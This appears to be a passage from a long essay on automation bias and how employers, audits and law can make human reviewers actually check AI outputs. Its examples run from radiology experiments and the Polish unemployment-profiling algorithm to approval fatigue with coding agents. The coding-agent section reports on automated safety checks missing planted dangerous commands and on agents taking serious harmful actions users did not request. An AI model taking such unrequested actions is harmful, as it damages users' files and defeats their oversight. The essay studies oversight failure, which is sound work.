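When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell by 60 percentage points among the inexperienced readers and by 37 among the very experienced ones. The readings were simulated, so nobody had an obvious reason to care more than anyone else about the results. The difference is therefore fairly good evidence that skill helps people resist a machine's errors. But even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The figures do not include how many of these they would have rated correctly alone, so some of the errors may have happened because the images were hard, not because the readers deferred to the machine.

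Other studies also find smaller effects among more experienced people. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The radiographers also trusted the AI less, which may explain their smaller drop, rather than a better ability to spot its errors.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* helps distinguish skill from distrust of AI. Doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with help from an invented AI. The researchers calculated an index of automation bias, in which values above 1 mean that the AI tended to mislead people toward a wrong diagnosis. The index was 1.4 among students and 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years' experience. If the experienced doctors had simply distrusted the AI, they should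 also have kept their own wrong diagnoses more often when it was right. A second index, which measures how often people did this, was 1.1 among students but only 0.68 among the experienced doctors. The experienced doctors thus seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, as the skill account predicts.

The wider evidence on expertise is mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review in preprint, found four studies in which experts followed an AI less often than novices and seven with no clear relationship. The published version counts ten studies instead of eleven and still calls the effect mixed. In four of the five studies that measured attitudes, experts trusted the AI less or found it less helpful. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts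 an AI's suggestions. Mosier and colleagues even found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

### Why expertise and stake are hard to separate

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed research on AI systems that help people analyse data. To work out why some studies find automation bias and others do not, they sorted the relevant studies by who took part and what the participants did.

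| Participants and task | Studies | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge | 5 | Found |
| People with relevant knowledge, on tasks unlike their own work | 2 | Found |
| Experts, on tasks like their own work | 3 | Much weaker evidence |
| Experts, on tasks like their own work | 4 | Not found |

Ziadeh and Knoche say nine studies found automation bias but describe ten, so the counts are approximate. They suggest that much of the bias came from participants with no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, while a doctor testing a tool for their own clinic has a reason to find its faults.

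Lack of skill explains the results in the table just as well as lack of responsibility. An online worker who judges whether a defendant will reoffend has neither training in the subject nor a stake in the answer, while the doctor has both. Many of the tasks in which people showed automation bias also involved predicting the future, which makes errors harder to spot however much someone cares.

The two studies of knowledgeable people on unfamiliar tasks might have separated the explanations, because the participants had expertise but little reason to care. The participants did show automation bias, which favours the incentive account. But one task was to label medical articles by topic, and a medical student may know a lot about disease without being good at that. The review also lacks the other comparison needed, a group of novices with a strong personal stake.

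Experience also changes what people feel responsible for. A senior radiologist has spent years signing reports and answering for them, and may bring that habit into an experiment where no patient is at risk. If the radiologist resists a wrong suggestion, the cause could be skill at reading images, a habit of taking responsibility, or both. Comparing people by years of experience cannot separate these causes.

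### Effort and trust as rival explanations

Accountability works partly by making effort worthwhile, so effort, unlike skill, is not a rival explanation to responsibility. But effort may explain why accountability helps in some settings and not in others. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention. Participants in flight simulators usually have to steer while watching the gauges, so accountability can lead them to check the gauges more often. The recruiters in Kupfer and colleagues' study had one task and up to ten minutes for each job. They had less reason to limit their effort, so there was less complacency for a reminder of responsibility to reduce.

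An experimenter could test this by doubling the workload of people who are already accountable. If their scrutiny fell sharply, effort would be a large part of the problem even among people who feel responsible. Employers may run such tests unintentionally, since *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that performance metrics and rewards can shape how much people rely on AI.

Trust is harder to rule out, because telling people that they will have to justify their decisions may also suggest that something is wrong with the machine, and so raise their estimate of p. Kupfer and colleagues found some evidence against this. They asked participants whether they had checked because the system might make errors, and the responsibility and basic groups both averaged 3.00 out of 5, compared with 4.03 for the warned group. The responsibility message did not seem to make people more suspicious of the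 system, but it did not detectably increase checking either.

On present evidence, people's beliefs about a system's errors seem to explain weak scrutiny at least as well as how responsible they feel. Information about errors reduced commission errors in Skitka's second experiment and led people to check more widely in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, while simply reminding people of their duty had no clear effect in either. Requiring people to justify their performance has worked better than reminding them, but mostly among students in simulators.

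### Experiments with current AI

Most of this work used simple aids or invented AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians who used a state-of-the-art language model showed automation bias even when the model's answer was wrong. Medical training evidently does not prevent deference to current models, but the trial, as described there, did not compare levels of accountability or skill.

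An experiment now under way varies accountability and trust separately. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, plan to ask about 400 people to forecast product demand, most of them with an AI's help. The researchers will tell some participants that they are responsible for the AI's errors, and others that an outside analytics team is responsible. They will also vary what they tell participants about the AI's development and reliability. A second experiment of the same size will separate three parts of accountability: who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output.

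This should show whether accountability affects reliance when people have the same information about the AI. But the analytics team is also supposed to monitor and correct the AI, so participants who hear about the team may reasonably think the forecasts are more accurate and rely on them for that reason. The main outcome is the weight of advice, which does not show whether people checked the AI's forecast. The plan does not vary skill.

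### Varying skill and responsibility together

A better test would vary skill and responsibility independently. Suppose researchers recruit people who are new to a task, such as checking invoices against contracts. They train half until they can find most errors when told to look, and train the other half for just as long in something unrelated. Within each half, they tell some people that a supervisor will ask them to explain a sample of their approvals, and the rest that the software's maker will be responsible for any mistakes.

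Everyone then reviews the same AI outputs, with the same information about how often the AI is wrong. The researchers plant a few errors and record which documents each person opens before approving. Such records are essential because

share of errors caught = share of wrong outputs checked × share of errors found when checked

Suppose responsibility affects only how often people check, raising it from 40% to 80%, while training affects only how many errors they find when they do, raising that from 30% to 60%. The four groups would then catch these shares of the errors:

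| | Software's maker answers for mistakes | Reviewer must explain approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% |
| Untrained | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% |

Trained people with little responsibility and untrained people with a lot would both catch 24%. A researcher could not tell the two groups apart from the approvals alone, but the records would show that the untrained group had checked twice as often. The records would also show whether training made people check more, as the inequality suggests it might.

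After the main task, the researchers could require everyone to check a fresh set of outputs to measure how many errors each person can find when made to look. They could also ask participants how often they think the AI is wrong, in case accountability changes that belief, and how many errors they think they would find, since people decide whether to check based on the skill they believe they have. The researchers should also count how often people reject correct outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests must measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. Otherwise, someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

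The experiment would have to be large. If people's checking rates typically differ by about 30 percentage points, it would need about 280 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of responsibility. Testing whether that effect is 10 points larger for trained than untrained people would take about 1,130, because the test compares two uncertain differences. Shah and Bliss had 52 participants, and Kupfer and colleagues had 93.

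Newly trained people are also an imperfect stand-in for veterans who have lost their skill, because novices know they are inexperienced while veterans may still feel able to catch any mistake. To study veterans, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months, have some of them regularly do the task without AI, and change who is held responsible for mistakes partway through.

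## How workplaces turn reviewers into approvers

The experiments described so far mostly changed what reviewers knew or had at stake. Employers also decide how many cases reviewers get, how long they can spend on each, what counts as good work and whether an objection changes anything. These decisions can weaken scrutiny even among people who have the skill and desire to check.

### Volume and targets

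Suppose a reviewer works seven hours a day and needs ten minutes to check a case properly. That allows 42 checks a day. If an AI drafts 300 decisions a day and the reviewer has to sign them all, at least 258 will go out without a proper check. With an error rate of 5%, 15 of the 300 drafts are wrong. A reviewer who picks 42 at random and finds 60% of the errors in them will catch 42 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 1.26 errors a day on average. Holding the reviewer responsible for all 15 would not give them more time to check. Training them to find 90% of the errors in the drafts they check would raise the average to 1.89 a day, still about an eighth of the total.

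Targets can make this worse. If a manager counts closed cases, a ten-minute check looks like lost time even when it prevents a serious error, because prevented errors don't appear in the figures. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, mostly judge the agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. For example, Anthropic promotes Claude Code's "auto mode", an automated check that replaces most permission prompts, partly by reporting that business users who adopted it ship about 25% more code changes.

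### Reasons required only for disagreement

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get and what they had to do in return. During an interview, a clerk entered answers to 16 questions. The software took eight more answers from its records, added up the points and recommended a profile. The clerk made the final choice, but had to give reasons only for departing from the recommendation. Clerks accepted 99.4% of the recommendations by one count, and more than 96% by another.

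A wrong profile could do real harm. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 33% of unemployed people were in profile III, which gave them no right to the regular employment programmes. It also says the rules made it difficult to move someone to a different profile.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why job centre clerks were reluctant to overrule an algorithm even when they were critical of it. They found that the reluctance depended on context, including government policy and how each job centre was organised.

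The rule about giving reasons shows how this can happen. Suppose the effort of writing a justification counts as a loss of 100 to the clerk, in the units used earlier, and a wrong profile causes a loss of 1,000. A clerk who bears the whole loss will write the justification, but one who bears 5% of it loses only 50 by staying silent and will let the error pass. The clerk may do this even after recognizing the error. Polish clerks had just interviewed the person in front of them, so they could have formed an opinion with almost no extra effort and still decided that it wasn't worth defending on paper.

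Some clerks disagreed in ways that the override rate did not capture. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe "invisible discretionary practices" that clerks used to work around the algorithm without openly correcting it. Since clerks entered two thirds of the answers, they could influence the result before the software calculated it. A clerk who chose an answer to get a particular profile would then accept the recommendation, and the records would count this as agreement. An override rate below 4% is therefore better evidence that clerks avoided open disagreement than that they weren't thinking.

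The case mainly shows the effects of rules and working conditions. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the same algorithm, sorts the influences on clerks' oversight into four kinds: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Offloading may have played some part, since Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska discuss responsibility for decisions as one way individual clerks differed. But an employer who wanted clerks to object more often could have started by changing the form, for instance to ask for a short reason in every case.

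### Objections that change little

Clerks could not correct some of the algorithm's faults. The labour ministry kept the scoring secret and tuned the formula on pilot data so that 60% of people would fall into profile II and 20% into each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. Under the law, profiles were supposed to reflect people's needs, but nobody could discover these quotas by examining one person's file. Clerks also had little control over what help a better profile would bring, because that depended on funding. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received a place on any programme.

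To include this in the inequality, let a be the chance that an objection changes the outcome. The gain from a check is then p · d · a · r · L. For the skilled reviewer who bears the whole loss, the gain was 30 when every objection succeeded. If only one in five succeeds, it falls to 6, below the cost of 20. To restore the incentive through punishment alone, the employer would have to make the reviewer bear more than three times the loss. A reviewer under that much pressure might object to everything, just to have an objection on record.

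Resistance to algorithms in child welfare agencies can be weak or strong. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes a two-year study of an agency whose caseworkers relied heavily on algorithms to assess children's mental health needs, choose foster carers and set the carers' pay. The law required caseworkers to use these tools, which frustrated them because they had no statistical training and the tools often ignored the practical limits of the child welfare system. They seem to have relied on the tools because they lacked the authority, and perhaps also the skill, to challenge a score. Their reliance is not good evidence that they wanted to hand over responsibility.

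By contrast, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that caseworkers readily set scores aside. The study analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, which reveal more about their reasoning than a log of approvals would. Caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When their decisions differed from the score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and on particular risk factors.

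This shows that officials do not always defer to a machine, but it does not show that the caseworkers scrutinized the scores well. Their explanations may have only justified decisions they had already made. They may also have deferred too much to the extreme scores, where a mistake could be most serious. Still, they had to discuss their cases with colleagues, and in that setting disagreeing with the algorithm seems to have been normal.

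### Three months of reviewing a tutoring assistant

Reviewers can also lose interest when they have enough time and freedom but never see what their work achieves. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant for a statistics course. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with students. Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week and comment on how the assistant behaved, or about 480 conversations across all eight tutors over twelve weeks.

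The tutors found this load manageable and felt free to do the work in their own way, but they complained that it was repetitive and that they could not tell whether it helped. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, and so changed the assistant's instructions only once, in the ninth week. The tutors also contradicted one another, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave.

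Faas and colleagues then changed the reviewing software. The tutors liked a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with one another, but they were still unsure whether their comments mattered. Software can show reviewers where they disagree, but someone in charge has to set the standard and act on the comments.

The tutors' problem was too little influence, rather than overload or a wish to offload responsibility. They wanted their comments to have more effect. The study had only eight participants, and it did not measure whether they missed more of the assistant's errors as their interest faded. But it suggests that cutting the workload, the obvious remedy for the reviewer with 300 drafts, would have done little for these tutors.

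### A human who makes the system acceptable

Organisations can benefit from having a reviewer even when they make careful review difficult. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies ask of them, such as spotting and correcting an algorithm's errors. Green argues that the policies still reassure the public, which lets governments adopt flawed or controversial algorithms without fixing them. When an algorithm causes harm, the presence of a human decision-maker lets the agency and the company that sold it "shirk accountability".

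The Polish algorithm fits this argument. The official description, that it only made recommendations and a clerk always decided, was accurate, but it drew attention to the clerk and away from the ministry that had set the quotas. Clerks could override individual results, but the algorithm stayed in use until a later government withdrew it, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the rules behind it violated data protection standards.

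Green proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a given decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. It could use the algorithm only if the public and its representatives then reviewed and approved this justification. In Poland, the ministry might have had to defend its quotas in such a review before anyone lost access to a programme.

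Green's argument is strongest when an agency could not have adopted an algorithm without promising human review. If that algorithm is worse than the process it replaced, a reviewer who catches a fifth of its errors has still helped to do harm. The same reviewer does some good if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway. The first step of Green's argument can also be challenged, since the caseworkers Eiermann and colleagues studied did disagree with their algorithm. Institutional review has weaknesses too, because a committee that has to approve dozens of algorithms a year could become as overloaded as the reviewer with 300 drafts.

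### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone" is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a reviewer who takes the blame for a system's failure protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it.

People can use machines to escape a sense of responsibility and still end up with more blame, because a reviewer who feels that the machine made the decision is still the official decision-maker. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that a person may stay responsible for the final decision while the system shifts their attention, confidence and sense of responsibility. In the drone experiment described earlier, participants whose software left them only one possible action felt less responsible for the crash, yet an accident report could still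 have named them as the operator.

A reviewer can therefore feel that the machine is responsible for a decision while the organisation holds the reviewer officially responsible. The reviewer may then not feel responsible for preventing errors they will have to answer for, and the managers who could prevent those errors may not expect to be held accountable.

Blame of this kind gives reviewers little reason to check decisions beforehand, because it usually comes long afterward and only in the few cases that attract attention. If reviewers cannot change the outcome, they also cannot avoid blame by working harder. Reviewers who expect blame may instead try to protect themselves, for example by following the prescribed procedure exactly, even when it is not a good way to find errors.

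### Approval logs from coding agents

People who supervise coding agents are often both the user and the overseer. Mitchell and colleagues point out that these users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. These users also have to approve one prompt after another, and many stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue.

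Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, described earlier, provides some evidence of this fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition is the most likely cause, because people don't lose the skill to recognize a destructive command within one session, and their responsibilities didn't change halfway through. But testers who click through quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones, so some of the later group may have been less careful from the start.

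Many users arrange to see fewer permission prompts. As of June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks. These users are delegating, but they seem to do it to save time and avoid interruptions. They own the files at risk, so an error would hurt them whether or not they had approved it.

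Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, far more than the testers did. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agrees that it is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that it still misses 11%. Human review would have added little in this test, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. They might have caught more if they had been asked about only those commands.

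Figures from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are less reliable because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

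### Do experienced users stop overseeing?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that as people get used to an agent, they move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, rather than simply giving up oversight. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's request and the point where the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users.

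Part of the increase may come from the settings, since a user who is asked to approve every action can stop the agent by refusing and has less need to interrupt it. In 32% of interruptions, users wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, which suggests that they were following its work. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, but a user can notice a delay without reading anything the agent has done.

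Interviews with developers support this more cautious reading. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the large technology company where the researchers worked. They rarely watched an agent while it ran, and tended to notice trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. The developers put more effort into limiting what the agent could do, agreeing on a plan with it beforehand and reviewing the result.

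When they reviewed the result, they relied on four shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof the code was correct, skimmed the agent's output and summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. The first shortcut may help explain why Claude Code's users reject its plans so much more often than its permission requests. A plan is short enough to read, and people who believe the agent will stick to it see little need to check the later steps.

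Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Agents produced a great deal of code, and developers understood it less well than code they had written themselves. After each correction, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. These are problems of workload, but the fourth shortcut is also a problem of skill. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". He checked the code but may not have been able to recognize a mistake.

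Little in the interviews suggests that developers used agents to escape responsibility, although the researchers did not set out to test this and people may not admit to it. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, with heavy users who mostly gave their agents small tasks. People who supervise today's agents on work that lasts for hours have more to review and probably rely more on shortcuts.

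How closely developers checked the code also depended on whether they would have to answer for it. One developer was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration. Another, whose code was part of a larger system, told the researchers, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Colleagues would rely on this developer to know exactly how the code worked when they made decisions, and might ask about it at the next meeting.

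## Assigning responsibility so that reviewers check

The developer who read every line of an agent's code expected colleagues to ask how it worked. Employers can deliberately create similar expectations. Under process accountability, people have to justify how they reached a decision, while under outcome accountability they answer only for the result. A radiologist might have to explain which parts of a scan they examined before accepting an AI's reading (process), or answer for the cancers they missed (outcome).

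### Answering for the method or the result

Most laboratory experiments favour process accountability, in which people must justify their method, over outcome accountability, in which they answer for the result. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral thesis, reviews this work. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, for example, found that people judged probabilities more accurately under process accountability. Simonson and Staw found that people accountable for their method put fewer extra resources into a failing project, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues later failed to replicate an effect from that study. Sluga notes that independent replications are very rare in this field. The thesis's own experiments were more favourable to outcome accountability than earlier ones were.

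Accountability of either kind can harm judgment. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift their views toward it, which is one reason managers who answer to their own staff give inflated performance ratings. People think more self-critically when they don't know the audience's views. They also need to know before they decide that they will be questioned, because people who find out afterwards tend to defend what they have already done. A reviewer who answers to the manager who bought the AI system may therefore approve too much, and one who faces questions only after a scandal will probably defend the approval.

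A much longer experiment favoured outcome accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017) randomly assigned 1,850 people to answer for their accuracy, their method or both. The participants spent ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

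| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often a written justification changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Individual forecasters differed less than these group averages. People who were held accountable for their method did about as well as the others on early questions but fell behind on later ones. Their justifications persuaded more readers, but readers who changed their forecasts in response did not gain more accuracy than they did from other people's justifications.

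Half of each person's method score came from other forecasters' ratings of their justifications, and half came from counts of activity, such as how often they updated a forecast and how many links they included. In earlier years, the people who did these things most had been the most accurate. But people rewarded for the activities followed the guidelines more diligently and forecast less accurately than people rewarded for accuracy. An employer who rewards reviewers for opening documents could similarly find that they open many documents but catch few errors.

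The forecasters had ten months and more than a hundred clear answers to learn from, while most laboratory experiments last a single session. Outcome accountability probably works best when people soon find out whether they were right. Many reviewers never learn how the outputs they approved turned out, so outcome accountability would put pressure on them without teaching them much.

### Paying only for correct answers

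A reviewer judged on results has good reason to follow a machine that is usually right. *When Thinking Pays Off* shows that this can go too far even when people know exactly how accurate they and the AI are. Suppose a person gains γ for a correct answer, loses β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ on solving the problem alone. If P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, the person does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

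P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

For example, suppose a correct answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty, and avoiding the effort of working alone is worth 1 penny. Someone who is right 90% of the time expects 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 4.4 pence from working alone. Copying an AI that is right 75% of the time brings an expected 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 pence, so this person copies the AI even though it is less accurate.

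The paper's remedy is a bonus for people who choose to work alone and get the answer right. In the experiment, 180 people classified 30 distorted images with AI advice. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more for a correct answer reached alone. A third also earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus available only when the AI had low confidence in its answer. The bonus limited to low-confidence answers reduced over-reliance and improved results. The bonus without that limit led people to pursue the reward even though it made them less accurate.

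By the same arithmetic, a flat bonus can reward people for ignoring much better advice. Someone who is right 70% of the time expects 0.7 × 6 − 1 = 3.2 pence from working alone, but only 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 pence from copying an AI that is right 95% of the time.

This study directly tested a remedy with AI advice, though the task was simple and the stakes were small. The targeted bonus also requires an AI that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. An employer copying the scheme would have to know which reviewers had really worked alone.

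### Auditing results or checks

Audits can hold reviewers accountable for either their results or their methods, and the two approaches need very different penalties. The skilled reviewer from earlier spends 20 on a check and finds 60% of errors, with 5% of outputs wrong. Suppose an auditor examines one approval in ten and imposes a penalty F for each error found. A check then saves the reviewer an expected 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.1 × F = 0.003F. This exceeds the effort of 20 only if F is above about 6,700, nearly seven times the loss of 1,000 that an error causes. Even a reviewer who checked everything would miss 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and be penalized for about two of them.

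If the auditor can instead see whether the reviewer made the check, the expected penalty for skipping it is 0.1 × F, whether or not the output was wrong. A penalty of just over 200 is enough to make reviewers check, and a careful reviewer is never penalized. This is a strong argument for judging reviewers on their method when errors are rare.

An auditor usually sees only traces of a check. If opening a file without reading it takes an effort of 2, a reviewer can avoid the penalty with an effort of 2 instead of 20. The auditor could ask the reviewer to explain a few randomly chosen approvals, which is harder to do without having read the files. The auditor could also track each reviewer's error rate over many cases, which would combine the two kinds of accountability. In the forecasting experiment, people held accountable for both were almost as accurate as those held accountable only for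 accuracy.

Whichever method they use, auditors need to examine cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI as well as cases where the reviewer overrode it. If they look only at overrides, a reviewer can avoid scrutiny by accepting every AI output.

### Signatures, reasons and protection

The argument for these audits, and for most other rules an employer might adopt, is extrapolated from experiments on forecasting, cheating and mock trials, and from arithmetic like the examples above.

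Personal sign-off makes an approval easier to trace to a person. It gives that person a reason to check only if someone may later examine the approval, and it gives them no extra time to check. More specific wording might help. Köbis and colleagues found that far fewer people cheated when they had to spell out the lie than when they could set a vague goal for a machine. Similarly, a lawyer might sign "reviewed" without checking the citations, but hesitate to sign "I opened every case cited here and found the quoted passage". This is a guess about reviewers, because the experiments involved reports of die rolls.

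When reviewers must give reasons only for overriding the AI, accepting its output is easier, as it was for the Polish clerks. Beck and colleagues found a similar but weak tendency when objecting took extra typing. Requiring a short reason for every decision would remove the imbalance, but the employer would pay for the extra work on every file, and reviewers might paste in the same sentence each time or have an AI write it. A form could ask for a fact from the file that does not appear in the AI's output, so that reviewers at least have to open the file. Written reasons could also help the person affected by the decision. Ji argues that oversight should preserve both the official's judgment and that person's ability to question and reshape the decision.

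Employers can also protect reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame as a wrong acceptance, a reviewer who wants to avoid blame objects only when at least 75% sure that the AI is wrong. If the employer promises to excuse most of the blame when the reviewer has recorded a good reason, a wrong override might bring half as much blame as a wrong acceptance, which would lower the threshold to 33%. Excusing every override would lower it to zero and encourage reviewers to object to everything. The mock-juror experiment on radiologists somewhat supports conditional protection, since jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who had read the scan without AI before dismissing a correct AI flag.

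### Making the organisation liable

An individual reviewer can read a file more carefully, but usually cannot hire a colleague or lower a target. Making the organisation that uses the AI liable puts the loss on a party that can do both. In the earlier example, an office receives 300 AI drafts a day and a reviewer can check 42. Checking one draft costs 20 and prevents an expected loss of 30. If the company bears the whole loss, it can spend 6,000 a day on checking every draft and avoid an expected loss of 9,000, so it has reason to employ eight reviewers. If the one existing reviewer bears the loss instead, the company gains nothing by hiring more. A liable company can also buy a better system or stop using AI for that task.

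This works only if the company expects to pay for the harm. If only one victim in three makes a claim, checking every draft still costs the company 6,000 but saves it only 3,000, so it will leave most drafts unchecked. The company may also pass the pressure down to its reviewers without giving them more time.

Legal liability may not change whom people hold responsible. In an experiment on expert advice, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) found that people's trust depended more on how well the human adviser performed than on how the AI supported the adviser. Even when the AI visibly caught and corrected errors, trust did not shift toward it. The paper concludes that people still held the human responsible, though it infers this from ratings of trust. People may therefore blame a reviewer who deals with the public for a failure even when the company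 is legally liable.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies and public bodies, not on the employee who reviews an output. Under the current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, providers (the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market) must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

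Some experimental evidence suggests that making people aware of automation bias helps. Explaining these errors to students in Skitka's experiment reduced their commission errors, but not their omission errors. A provider could satisfy the wording with a warning in the manual and leave reviewers just as likely to miss whatever the system fails to flag.

For systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation is important because pairs who shared the monitoring in Skitka's simulator did no better than people working alone. A rule like this might have protected Angela Lipps, but EU or national law can waive it for the police where it would be disproportionate.

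The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which would help an auditor examine agreements as well as overrides.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply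 by 2 August 2030. A private employer could start using a hiring tool in November 2027 and continue using it for years without having to follow these rules.

The amendment also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The wording of Article 14 did not change.

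One reason for the delay was that companies lacked technical standards they could follow to show compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. Oversight is also hard to test. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but cannot as easily establish whether reviewers remain aware of their own bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) makes this point about effective oversight in general, and notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements.

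### Responsibility and control

One objection is that no law can make a person feel responsible. Even if a company trains a reviewer, gives them full authority to reject outputs and collects their signature, the reviewer may still think of each decision as the machine's.

The objection is right about feelings, but people can check carefully without feeling more responsible. The law can require employers to provide the time, authority and competence that checking depends on. Authority may even indirectly make reviewers feel more responsible, since people in the drone experiment felt more responsible for a crash when they had at least two actions to choose from.

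Article 26 explicitly covers authority and competence but does not mention time. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A company that gave one well-trained reviewer 300 drafts a day might argue that it had complied, and a regulator would have to reply that "necessary support" includes enough time to read them. The amended Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on both articles, which could settle the question.

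Holding reviewers responsible without giving them control is unfair, because they take the blame for harm they could not have prevented. It is also ineffective, because reviewers gain nothing by checking if their objections cannot change the outcome, however much of the loss they bear. Putting more blame on people who already serve as a moral crumple zone would therefore not make them check more carefully.

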